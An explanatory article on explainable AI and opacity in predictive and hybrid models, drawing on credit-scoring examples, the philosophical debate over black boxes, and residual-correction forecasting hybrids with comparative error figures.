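# Explainable AI and the black-box problem in hybrid predictive models used for decision support

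## Predictive models, decision support and the basic vocabulary

Explainable AI is a field of research into methods that help people understand how a computer model reached its output. Its central problem is the black box, a model whose outputs a person can see but whose workings they cannot follow, whether because of secrecy, lack of training or complexity. Hybrid predictive models add, chain or choose between the outputs of two or more different kinds of model. This complicates the problem because an explanation of one component may leave out what another did. Banks, hospitals and retailers use such predictions when they decide on loans, treatments and stock levels.

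### A function fitted to past cases

A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an estimate of something not yet known about it. The items in the description are called features. For a loan, they might include the applicant's debts, the age of the oldest account and the number of late payments. The unknown being estimated is called the target, which in this example is whether the applicant will repay. The lender fits the function to training data, a collection of past cases with known outcomes.

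One public dataset, from the American credit-scoring company FICO, contains 10,459 applications by homeowners for a line of credit secured on the home, each with 23 features, mostly from the applicant's credit report. The target is "Bad" for anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on payments in the two years after the account opened, and "Good" for everyone else. Researchers at IBM fitted three models to these records in a tutorial for AI Explainability 360, their open-source toolkit of explanation methods.

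Fitting a model means searching a family of functions for the one with the smallest average error on the training data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) write the core of the task as choosing the function f to minimise (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ), where zᵢ is the i-th past case, n is the number of cases, and Loss penalises predictions that differ from the recorded outcome.

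A function can score well on that measure by reproducing chance patterns in the training cases, so modellers hold some cases back and check the fitted function on those too. Training accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the cases used for fitting, and test accuracy is the share on the cases held back. Rudin and colleagues show two decision trees for a classic benchmark problem. The larger tree, with 16 end points, had a training accuracy of 75.74% and a test accuracy of 69.44%. The smaller, with nine, had 81.07% and 73.15%. Both were less accurate on the held-back cases. The smaller tree was more accurate on both sets because a newer algorithm had searched for the best overall balance of accuracy and size, while the older algorithm that built the larger tree had added splits one at a time and never revised a bad one.

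An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how common each outcome is. In the FICO data, 5,459 applicants are Bad and 5,000 are Good, so predicting "Bad" for everybody would be right 52% of the time. In an ordinary loan book, where perhaps three borrowers in a hundred default, predicting "no default" for everybody would be 97% accurate but useless for identifying defaulters. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) makes the same criticism of accuracy in credit risk, and adds that a missed default costs the lender far more than a false alarm.

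Lenders want a predicted probability, not just a yes or no. These probabilities are reliable if, for example, about one in five applicants with a predicted risk of 20% goes on to default. For one refused applicant, number 1272 in the test data, the IBM tutorial lists "prediction probabilities" of 0.41 for Bad and −0.39 for Good. Probabilities can't be negative, and these are in fact the network's raw scores. The standard conversion gives a probability of about 69% for Bad, not the 41% a loan officer might take from the tutorial's output.

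### The kinds of model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, converts the sum z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). IBM's tutorial includes a logistic regression model that uses simple conditions as some of its features. Meeting one of them, carrying a balance on no more than five revolving accounts such as credit cards, adds 0.42 to z. This multiplies the odds of timely repayment by about 1.5, whatever else is in the applicant's file. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), logistic regression became the industry default partly because people can read its coefficients directly, and nothing has displaced it in regulated retail lending.

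A rule list is a series of if-then-else statements in a fixed order, and the first one whose condition holds determines the prediction. IBM's simplest model is similar, but it has two rules whose order does not matter. It predicts Bad for applicants with at most 17 satisfactory accounts if their external risk estimate (a summary of other risk markers, where higher is better) is at most 75, and for applicants with more than 17 if the estimate is at most 72. It predicts Good for everyone else.

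A decision tree arranges such conditions in branches. Each internal node tests one condition, each end point (a leaf) holds a prediction, and every case follows one path from the top to a leaf.

A tree ensemble combines many trees, often hundreds. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the data, then averages the trees' predictions or takes a vote. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that because each tree may use several features, it becomes hard to gauge what any one feature contributes, or even whether a higher value makes a loan look safer or riskier.

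A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result before passing it on. IBM's example, in which 23 features feed ten units and those ten feed two outputs, is tiny by current standards but already has 262 adjustable numbers. Anyone can print them out, but *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, states that such raw values are meaningless to a reader even in very basic networks.

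Added complexity improved accuracy little on the FICO data. The two-rule model reached 69.7% test accuracy, the logistic model 72.6% and the network 72.2%. These figures don't show whether the logistic model or the network is more accurate, because IBM's researchers prepared the data differently for the network and a gap of less than half a point could easily be chance. *A comparative analysis* found that random forests and boosting outperformed both single trees and logistic regression in all its tests, and by a wider margin, which gives lenders a real reason to use models they cannot interpret.

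### The model advises, a person decides

A decision support system gives a model's output to a person, who then makes the decision. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes one at a car manufacturer, where a model suggests how much the company should contribute to the labour and parts costs of a repair as a gesture of goodwill, and human assessors decide. *CredWise* (2026), a proposal for a credit-risk system, also treats the prediction model as one part of a larger workflow. The other parts may have to show how reliable the probability is, why the model made that prediction, and what other evidence is relevant to the case.

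Suppose a loan officer sees a default risk p of 12% beside an application, and the bank earns 1,000 on a repaid loan but loses 10,000 on a default. Lending is profitable on average only if 1,000 × (1 − p) exceeds 10,000 × p, which means p must be below 1/11, or about 9%. A risk of 12% is therefore too high, even though the applicant has an 88% chance of repaying.

The officer may also have information that was not in the model's data. For example, the applicant may have started a better job last month, or a late payment on file may be a clerical error. Whether this information should change the decision depends on what produced the 12%, which the number alone does not show. The officer has grounds to override the model if the disputed late payment accounts for most of the figure, but the correction matters much less if the figure rests on undisputed debts.

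### Who wants an explanation

People other than the officer may also have reasons to ask for an explanation. CERRE derives four audiences from European law. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced IBM's toolkit, describes much the same people by what they want from an explanation.

- The developer wants to know where the model is more or less confident, in order to improve it.
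- The decision-maker, here the loan officer, wants to check whether the recommendation for this applicant is justified.
- The person affected wants the main reasons for a refusal and some idea of what would reverse it.
- The auditor, who may be a regulator or a judge, usually wants to know whether the system as a whole complies with the law.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formality and accountability auditors and regulators need from an explanation may conflict with the simplicity end-users look for. CERRE observes that a person in the middle of a decision needs a short explanation, while someone contesting a decision afterwards can study the details.

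*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) starts from a bank's need to explain to an applicant which characteristics of their credit record account for an unfavourable score. The bank cannot do this just by pointing to a familiar bad sign, such as heavy use of available credit, because even if the sign is present, the score may have resulted from something else.

Explanation tools have so far served developers best. In the interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), people debugging models were the most common users of explanations. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which takes credit scoring as its example, still describes the outputs of current tools as aimed at developers and alien to people without machine-learning experience.

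For a loan officer reviewing applicant 1272, IBM's tutorial retrieves five similar past applicants. The closest, with 78% of the total weight, had a risk estimate of 73 and 19 satisfactory accounts, compared with 65 and 17 for applicant 1272. The tutorial's code selects the five from cases that the network itself labelled Bad, regardless of whether those borrowers repaid. The comparison therefore shows that the network gives similar people the same label, not that the label is right. An officer might easily mistake it for evidence that people like applicant 1272 fail to pay.

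### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A developer can make a model's predictions explainable in two ways. The first is to choose an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. The second is to train a black-box model and then apply a separate method to it, which produces a post hoc explanation. Such a method might assign each feature a share of the prediction, or fit a simpler model that approximates the black box and that people can read instead.

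Developers can favour interpretable models by adding a penalty term to the fitting task. In the notation of Rudin and colleagues, they minimise (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f), where the penalty might be the number of leaves in a tree and the constant C sets how much accuracy to trade for a smaller penalty. Post hoc methods explain a function after it has been fitted, so the fitting does not have to favour a readable one.

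The two-rule model's refusal of applicant 1272 has a complete explanation: the risk estimate of 65 is below 75, and the applicant's 17 accounts do not exceed the threshold of 17. The neural network also predicts Bad for this applicant, but its reason may be different. The rule uses two features and the network uses 23, and two functions can give the same answer by different calculations. A post hoc method has to identify what the network did, and it can get this wrong.

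*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, reports no consensus on the exact meanings of "interpretable" and "explainable" and uses the two loosely as synonyms. Whatever the terms, the distinction between building a readable model and explaining an unreadable one is worth keeping. Rudin and colleagues see a wide gap between the two and argue that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models wherever possible.

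A model's form does not guarantee that people can interpret it. In the study by Haas and colleagues, staff at a car manufacturer preferred lists of the most important features to explanations in the form of rules. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the company already had a rule-based system. Their best guess was that the old rules had grown so complex over a decade that staff no longer found them interpretable.

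### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single prediction, and a global explanation describes the behaviour of the entire model. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, give the example of a customer who asks why the interest rate on a particular mortgage is so high. That customer needs a local explanation. An auditor who wants to know how much weight a lender's model puts on missed payments across all applicants needs a global one.

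Both transparent models and black boxes can have global and local explanations. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, use the example of a shallow decision tree, where the whole tree is a global explanation and the path that one case takes through it is a local one. With a black box, each kind needs its own post hoc technique, and a good local explanation for one applicant may not apply to the next.

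Haas and colleagues found that all their groups generally preferred to inspect specific cases and draw conclusions from those, although they had assumed that managers and auditors would want the global view and everyone else the local. Their final survey had 23 respondents at one company, and it recorded what people liked, which may not be what helps them.

Any explanation given to someone making a decision therefore raises three questions: whether it matches what the model computed, whether it gives reasons someone can use, for instance to contest a refusal or improve the next application, and whether people decide better with it than without it. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another. A printout of all 262 numbers in IBM's network matches the model exactly but gives applicant 1272 no usable reason. The two-rule model gives a clear reason, but that reason may have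 played no part in the network's answer. Even with an explanation that is both accurate and clear, a loan officer might still approve the wrong loans.

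## What makes an algorithm opaque, and whether that is a problem

If a bank used IBM's two-rule model to refuse applicant 1272 but kept the model secret, the applicant could not see the reason, even though it would be only two lines long. Publishing the model would solve that problem, but publishing the neural network's 262 numbers would not help the applicant understand a refusal. A useful definition of opacity therefore has to include both whom a model is opaque to and why.

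### Where opacity comes from

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. A company or state may keep the system's workings secret. People who can see the workings may lack the technical training to understand them. The opacity may also come from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates, in which case neither publishing the workings nor technical education removes it.

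Burrell traces this last form of opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way people reason. Training looks for the combinations of numbers that give the lowest average error, whether or not they match a concept anyone has. One tree in an ensemble might split applicants at a debt of 4,317 and another at 4,402, only because those splits reduced the error on the training cases.

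Some definitions of opacity refer only to the algorithm. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) treats opacity as the inability of learning algorithms to represent what they have learned in an intelligible way. The philosopher Paul Humphreys instead calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) discusses his work at length.

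That is a demanding standard, and even IBM's two-rule model may not meet it. A loan officer can apply both rules correctly without knowing why the applicant's external risk estimate, which is itself a summary, was 65.

The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) restates Humphreys's idea in practical terms, treating a model as opaque when the responsible person cannot survey its steps in time to use the result. Whether they can depends on how much effort the checking takes and how valuable the output is. On this reading, the same model can be opaque to an officer with ten minutes per file and transparent to an auditor with a month.

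### What it would take to see inside

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three properties that people might mean by transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might test whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A model has algorithmic transparency if people understand the procedure used to fit it. Mathematicians can prove that fitting a linear model converges to a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

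A 2019 survey also titled *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* treats these properties as nested, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A lender could write a rule with two anonymous inputs, V1 and V2, that anyone could apply in seconds without knowing what the inputs measured, so the rule would be simulatable but not decomposable.

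Parts of a model can mislead even when they have a meaning. Lipton points out that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether other features record old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

A model's size also affects how opaque it is. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable, because a very large one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Some experiments now take size into account. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

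Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program that a skilled user might lack even when nothing is kept secret. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the program follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one run, on particular hardware and data. A person can have any one of these without the others. Someone who had read every line of a program that predicts reoffending could still miss that its arrest records reflect racially skewed policing, because the fault is in the data.

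Her discussion of climate models is relevant to anyone who combines models. Scientists assemble a climate model from sub-models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, then add kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical motivation, to make the combined model run. These fixes may change what it computes, so a scientist who knows the algorithm of every sub-model may still not know the algorithm of the whole.

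Creel also argues that tracing one case through a model isn't enough to make the model transparent. The case might have taken the simplest path, such as one that leads straight to an error message.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a lender scores applicants with ten weights that it keeps secret from everyone outside the bank. The scorecard is opaque to applicants only because it is secret. The bank's own staff can simulate it and would learn nothing new from an explanation method. Lenders have a reason to keep a score secret, because applicants can game it if they understand it. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

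Publishing the model would remove that scorecard's opacity, but it would do much less for a large ensemble. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019), which proposes dividing cases between an interpretable model and a black box, used boosted ensembles of 800 trees among its black boxes. If each tree is five levels deep, the ensemble has up to 25,600 leaves, and one prediction takes 4,000 comparisons, which would take a person a little over an hour at one per second. Each comparison is easy to understand, and textbooks describe the boosting procedure. With open-source code and published trees, an auditor could check that the bank ran the model it claims. But nobody could keep track of 800 small adjustments and say what the applicant's debts contributed to the prediction.

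The same experiments included a linear model fitted with Lasso, a method that pushes many weights to zero. For predicting delinquency from a survey of 4,023 young people, the Lasso model kept 303 non-zero weights, and Wang and Lin call it practically a black box. It was also the most accurate model they tried on those data, at 90.9% against 90.4% for the best ensembles, though the difference is about four of the roughly 805 test cases.

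This model is a black box in only one of Lipton's senses. Nobody can contemplate 303 weights at once, so the model is not simulatable as a whole. But each weight has a stated meaning, usually an answer to a survey question, and the theory of Lasso fitting is well developed. The data had 55 features, so a prediction for a single child probably uses only about 55 of the weights, which a patient person could add up in a few minutes. Wang and Lin kept their rule-based models and trees below 30 rules or leaves, but that limit is a convention, since no particular number of parts turns a readable model into a black box.

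Foundation models for tables and time series change where some of the opacity lies. Developers pre-train them on a very large collection of datasets, and users apply them to their own data with little or no further fitting. For example, TabPFN, a neural network for tables, takes a lender's past cases and the new application together as input and returns a prediction without adjusting its weights.

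*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data produced a model's parameters, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why an input led to an output. With TabPFN, the lender's past cases are part of the input, so explaining a refusal also means accounting for every earlier borrower in the file. The lender did not carry out the pre-training and may know little about it. The same is largely true of a retailer who forecasts sales with a pre-trained time-series model. These models increase opacity, but it still comes from complexity and sometimes also from a supplier's secrecy, both of which Burrell's categories cover.

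### The argument from opacity

The case against using opaque models for decisions about loans or treatment usually has roughly this form:

1. A person who decides with a model's help must be able to detect its errors, justify the decision and take responsibility for it.
2. Each of these requires access to the model's reasoning.
3. An opaque model denies the person that access.
4. Relying on an opaque model for such decisions is therefore objectionable.

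Critics of the argument mostly dispute its second step, not the duties in the first, and their case is stronger for some of those duties than for others.

### Detecting errors

Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less treatment and the prediction would have stopped being true. Test cases held back from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients among them had received the extra care too.

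In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan responds to such arguments by saying that interpretability is usually a means to another end, such as justification or non-discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve that end. A bank can compare refusal rates between groups without knowing how its model works. The officer who suspects that a late payment on file is a clerical error can rerun the model without it and see whether the 12% falls. Creel's own paper gives an example in which cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same function in two software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had missed.

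These checks work best for errors that someone already suspects. An analyst who thinks of asthma can query a black box about it, but one who does not may find the problem only by reading the model. Repairing an error can also require a closer look than detecting it. The cosmologists had to examine numerical details, such as integration accuracy, before their two packages agreed. Without access to the model's reasoning, decision-makers can therefore still detect many errors, but they lose one of the few ways to find errors nobody thought to test for.

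### Justifying the decision

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) describes what designers of early expert systems meant by justifying a recommendation. The system, or the expert relying on it, had to show that the recommendation was reasonable given the causal relationships in the field and the principles for acting on them.

London replies that medicine itself often fails this test. *The Deception of Certainty* recounts his argument that doctors used aspirin and lithium for many years without understanding how they worked, while some treatments based on causal theories turned out to be mistaken. London thinks accuracy established by careful empirical work matters most. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which advises physicians to avoid straightforward uses of black boxes, calls this the best objection to its own position.

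The comparison holds only if someone has tested the model as thoroughly as the drug. Researchers tested lithium in randomised clinical trials, giving it to patients and recording what happened. A model's high score on old records is weaker evidence, as the pneumonia model shows. A trial in which that model directed patients' care might well have revealed its mistake about asthma, though at some risk to the patients.

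Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, generalize the reply into a view they call computational reliabilism: a person can be justified in believing an output because a reliable process produced it, even without knowing how the process works. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, counts a system as reliable if it tends to give true or scientifically valid outputs across an appropriate range of cases, so a good record so far is not enough. Evidence of reliability comes from technical performance, including validation against independent data; the use of established scientific knowledge in building the system; and scrutiny by a wider community, for example through attempts to replicate results.

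Durán uses a notorious example to show why accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016 Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. They reported an AUC of 0.954, which means that the network would give the "criminal" the higher score about 95% of the time when comparing one random photograph from each group. (Durán reads the figure as 95% of classifications being correct, which AUC does not measure.) When they retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that its output is still unjustified, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network leaves out.

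He adds that looking inside the network would not help, since the functions that produced an output cannot also justify it. In a footnote, however, he allows that a defender of explainable AI could ask whether the network was using anything scientifically relevant. An explanation showing that it was responding to the type of camera, for example, would count against its reliability. Explanations can therefore be part of the evidence that reliabilism requires, so the two approaches are less opposed than Durán's contrast suggests.

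Reliabilism also leaves practical questions open. Durán acknowledges that he offers no complete rule for weighing conflicting indicators, and a system that is right in most cases may still make rare but serious errors. The amount of evidence about a model's reliability also differs greatly between uses. A retailer learns within days or weeks whether a sales forecast was right. In the FICO data, the outcome could take two years to appear, and a bank does not normally learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If a bank wrongly refuses a whole group of people because of its model, its later records will contain few repaid loans from that group with which to correct the model. Testing is therefore a much better substitute for understanding in stock control than in lending.

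Even perfect evidence that a model is reliable would justify only the belief that an applicant's risk is 12%. The applicant may also be owed a reason for being refused, and some laws require one. *"Just" accuracy?* accepts London's point that medical knowledge is incomplete, but argues that when AI helps to allocate medical resources, a fair procedure requires explainability as well as accuracy.

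### Taking responsibility

Durán and Jongsma similarly limit their claim, saying that trust in an output is not enough to justify acting on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they emphasize this gap between justified belief and justified action. A doctor may have good grounds to believe a diagnosis and still be unable to answer for a decision that harms the patient. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, professional and legal responsibility for such harm remains partly unresolved when AI has supported the diagnosis.

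A common defence of opaque algorithms is that human decision-makers are opaque too. Lipton agrees that people have none of his three kinds of transparency, and adds that they may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. United Nations University's *Rational opacity* counters that people can question a flawed human judgment, appeal against it and, with persistence, overturn it, but that such challenges are largely illusory when an algorithm is embedded in a system that processes millions of decisions a day.

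This answer concerns institutions more than the inner workings of models. A bank could authorize a named employee to overturn refusals whatever model it used, and it could refuse to hear appeals even if its scorecard were perfectly readable. *Seeing without knowing*, which lists ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, also questions whether opening a black box would ever be enough to hold a system to account.

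However, a person appealing a decision needs something to dispute. Lipton suggests that an explanation helps people contest a decision only if it rests on claims they could show to be false, and if the decision can change when they do. An applicant who is told only that a well-tested model estimated her risk at 12% has no such claim to check. If she is told that the score depends heavily on a missed payment in March, she can look for a receipt showing that she paid.

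## What a hybrid predictive model is, and where its reasoning lies

An applicant can look for that receipt only if the explanation identifies what affected the score. In a hybrid predictive model, two or more models may have affected it, and often a person can interpret only one of them.

### What counts as a hybrid

A hybrid predictive model combines models of different kinds. Developers can add the models' outputs together, feed one model's output into the next, or choose between the models. *On Explanations for Hybrid Artificial Intelligence* (Nolle, Stahl and El-Mihoub, 2023) describes a similar scheme for AI systems in general, in which subsystems run in sequence, in parallel, with a "mixer" that combines their results, or one inside the other.

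Papers also use "hybrid" in other senses. Khatun, Mim and colleagues (2025), in *A hybrid framework of statistical, machine learning, and explainable AI methods*, studied school dropout in Bangladesh. Their "hybrid" is a workflow that applies statistical tests, machine learning and post hoc explanations to the same survey. Their best predictions came from a single gradient-boosting model, which is an ordinary black box.

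*A Dual Generalized Long Memory Modelling for Forecasting Electricity Spot Price* (2022) allows hybrids to be "homogeneous", for example several neural networks with different configurations. By the definition above, such a model is an ensemble, like a random forest, because its members are all of one kind. *Probabilistic AutoRegressive Neural Networks for Accurate Long-range Forecasting* (2022) calls any weighted combination of forecasts an ensemble and describes hybrids as splitting a series into linear and non-linear parts. Because these definitions differ, a reader needs to find the formula that produces the final number to know what "hybrid" means in a given paper.

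### Adding a correction

An additive hybrid sums the outputs of two models, f(x) = a(x) + b(x). The usual method in forecasting comes from a 2003 paper by Zhang. As *Improving forecasting accuracy of time series data using a new ARIMA-ANN hybrid* (2018) explains, Zhang assumed that a time series is the sum of a linear and a non-linear component. The modeller first fits a linear statistical model and subtracts its forecasts from the observed values to get the residuals. A neural network then learns to predict the next residual, and the final forecast is the sum of the two predictions.

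Contini, Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2025), in *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting*, used this approach to forecast airlines' fuel purchases at Copenhagen Airport over the next 30 days. One version of their first model was SARIMAX, which forecasts a series from a weighted sum of its recent values and forecast errors, the same terms from earlier seasons, and outside variables such as flight schedules. The second model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and uses learned gates to control what it carries forward in memory.

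A planner can read the SARIMAX weights and see, for instance, how much each scheduled flight adds to the statistical forecast. The planner can also find the size of the LSTM's correction for any day by subtracting the statistical forecast from the final one, but can't see the reason for the correction.

### Chaining models

A serial hybrid passes one model's output to another, computing f(x) = h₂(h₁(x)). For example, a bank might use a neural network to turn the text of a loan application into 50 numbers, then feed those numbers to boosted trees. People can't follow how either stage reaches its output. Replacing the trees with a short rule list would help little, because the rules would test numbers that nobody can interpret.

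A readable second stage is useful only if the first stage gives it inputs that people can understand. Quesada, del Jesus and González (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe Greybox XAI, in which a neural network detects the parts of an object in an image and a transparent model classifies the object from those parts. A person could see that the system labelled an object a car because the network detected wheels and a windscreen, but not why the network detected them.

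Stacking is a serial arrangement in which a second model learns to combine the predictions of several first-stage models, preferably using predictions for cases those models were not fitted to. If the second model is a weighted sum, a person can see how much each prediction counts, but not how a black-box model produced its prediction. Contini and colleagues also call their residual correction stacking, but their LSTM predicts the first model's errors rather than learning how to weight different forecasts.

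The same two models can form either an additive or a serial hybrid. In Khashei and Bijari's method, which *Improving forecasting accuracy* also describes, the neural network takes the linear forecast, the residuals and the original data as inputs, and its output is the final forecast. They wanted to avoid assuming that the components add up. However, the planner no longer sees a separate correction, because the linear forecast is now one of several inputs. The final forecast may follow it, reverse it or not depend on it at all.

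### Choosing between models

A gated hybrid computes f(x) = a(x) if x falls inside some region R, and b(x) otherwise. Wang and Lin's hybrid works this way, with rules as a and a black box as b. A case inside R gets a complete explanation, because the rule that applied is all of the reasoning. For a case outside R, a person learns only that no rule applied. If the rules cover 70% of cases, an applicant in the other 30% is no better off than under a pure black box, however good the rules are.

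The gate may also be opaque. *A Dual Generalized Long Memory Modelling* mentions neural networks joined by a gating network, which is itself a neural network. With such a gate, a person may be able to understand the component that handled a case without knowing why the gate sent the case to it.

### Building in physical equations or expert rules

Some hybrids include equations from science. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) describes a serial hybrid for predicting river flow:

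- θ = LSTM(x, A)
- q = HBV(θ, x)

The LSTM takes x, which includes the weather over a river basin, and A, the basin's attributes, and outputs parameters θ. HBV, a conventional rainfall-runoff model, then computes the flow q from x and θ. The developers train both stages together to reduce the error in q. A hydrologist can follow the water through HBV's equations and check whether a parameter is physically plausible, but can't tell from the equations why the LSTM produced that value. If the LSTM also varies parameters over time, more of the day-to-day behaviour may come from this opaque stage.

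Other designs put the neural network after the physical model. *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs can approach state-of-the-art hydrologic prediction accuracy* (2022) reports on an earlier model of 591 river basins that passed the output of a physical model through a neural correction layer. Hydrologists score such models by Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. The median score was 0.48 without the layer and 0.71 with it. Much of the model's skill depended on a layer that has no physical interpretation, and the 2022 paper suggests that a design without such a layer might be easier to interpret.

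Expert rules can be added at any of these points. A retailer's rule that the forecast must not be lower than the orders already placed would be applied last, to the model's output. The rule is easy to understand, but it explains the forecast only on days when the model's output is lower than those orders.

### Whether one readable part makes the whole readable

Quesada and colleagues present hybrids as a way to combine the accuracy of black boxes with the transparency of interpretable models, and one of their examples is an ARIMA-LSTM model. (ARIMA is SARIMAX without the seasonal terms and outside variables.) *Hybrid SARIMA—LSTM Model for Local Weather Forecasting* (Rajeev, Ashoka and Tiparaddi, 2026) also calls its hybrid's forecasts interpretable.

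Suppose demand for a product was 960 units last week. In an additive hybrid, the readable statistical model forecasts 1,000 units for next week and the neural network subtracts 150, so the final forecast is 850. The statistical model's weights explain a rise of 40 units, but the hybrid predicts a fall of 110. A stock manager who looks up those weights will find good reasons to order more, even though the final forecast supports ordering less.

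The manager wants to know why demand will change, and the correction of 150 is nearly four times the change that the readable part predicts, although it is only 15% of the readable forecast. A downward correction of less than 40 would not have reversed the predicted direction. Developers can easily count how often the correction reverses the direction on past data, and that count would be more informative than the label "interpretable". They can also show the manager both steps, +40 from the statistical model and −150 from the network, which at least makes the unexplained part visible.

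Some designs limit the correction. Rajeev and colleagues forecast New York's daily temperature 293 days ahead, and from the sixth day they multiply the LSTM's correction by 0.92. If the factor compounds daily, as their description suggests, the correction halves by about day 14 and is down to 1% by day 60. After that the forecast is almost entirely SARIMA, which a person can read. Reading it reveals a questionable setting. The paper describes the model's 12-step seasonal cycle as monthly, but on daily data 12 steps are 12 days, an unlikely seasonal cycle for New York's temperature.

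In these examples the modeller fits the readable part first and then keeps it fixed. If the modeller instead trains both parts of an additive hybrid together, even the readable part's weights can be misleading. Suppose demand rises by 20 units for each percentage point of discount, and both the linear part and the network receive the discount as an input. The linear part could have a weight of 20 while the network adds nothing for the discount, a weight of 0 while the network adds 20 per point, or a weight of −30 while the network adds 50. All three versions make the same predictions, so the modeller cannot tell from the training data which is right.

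*A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023) calls the readable part identified only if no truly different version of it would give the same loss. In one example from *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024), where the readable part was not identified, the network absorbed almost all of the linear effect.

The remedy is to remove from the network's output everything that a linear function of the readable features could reproduce, and leave it to the linear part. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that this makes the linear part identifiable. In the discount example, the correction would restore the weight of 20. The network could still respond to discounts non-linearly, for instance if demand jumps once the discount passes 30%, so even the corrected weight may not describe the discount's full effect.

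### When the second model improves the forecast

A planner might accept an unexplained correction if it made forecasts more accurate. Zhang's hybrid was more accurate than both of its components on three well-known series: sunspots, Canadian lynx numbers and the pound-dollar exchange rate. But Taskaya-Temizel and Casey (2005), in *A Comparative Study of Autoregressive Neural Network Hybrids*, warned that such combinations may underestimate the relationship between the linear and non-linear components. Using nine data sets, they showed that a combined forecast can be much less accurate than its components' forecasts.

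The arithmetic of residual correction shows why. Let e be the first model's error and ê the network's prediction of that error. The hybrid's error is then e − ê, as Lian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification*, set out, so a correction helps only if ê is closer to e than zero is. The average squared error of the hybrid is

mean(e²) − 2 × mean(e × ê) + mean(ê²).

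If the residuals are pure noise, the middle term averages zero, so the corrections only add their own squares to the squared error. For example, if the first model's errors are typically about 100 units and the corrections about 50, the mean squared error rises from 10,000 to 12,500.

Recent studies report mixed results. The table includes the three studies on jet fuel, temperature and share prices, and adds one on electricity demand, *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (Maneshni, 2025). Lower figures are better, but figures can be compared only within a row.

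| Forecast | Error measure | First model alone | Second model alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet fuel, flag carrier | Root mean squared error (scaled) | 0.971 | 1.030 | 0.975 |
| Jet fuel, low-cost carrier | Root mean squared error (scaled) | 0.253 | 0.248 | 0.443 |
| Jet fuel, airport total | Root mean squared error (scaled) | 0.516 | 0.552 | 0.543 |
| Volatility of five US assets | Mean squared error | 0.3049 | 0.2649 | 0.3594 |
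| New York temperature | Mean absolute error | 2.65 °C | 8.01 °C | 2.41 °C |
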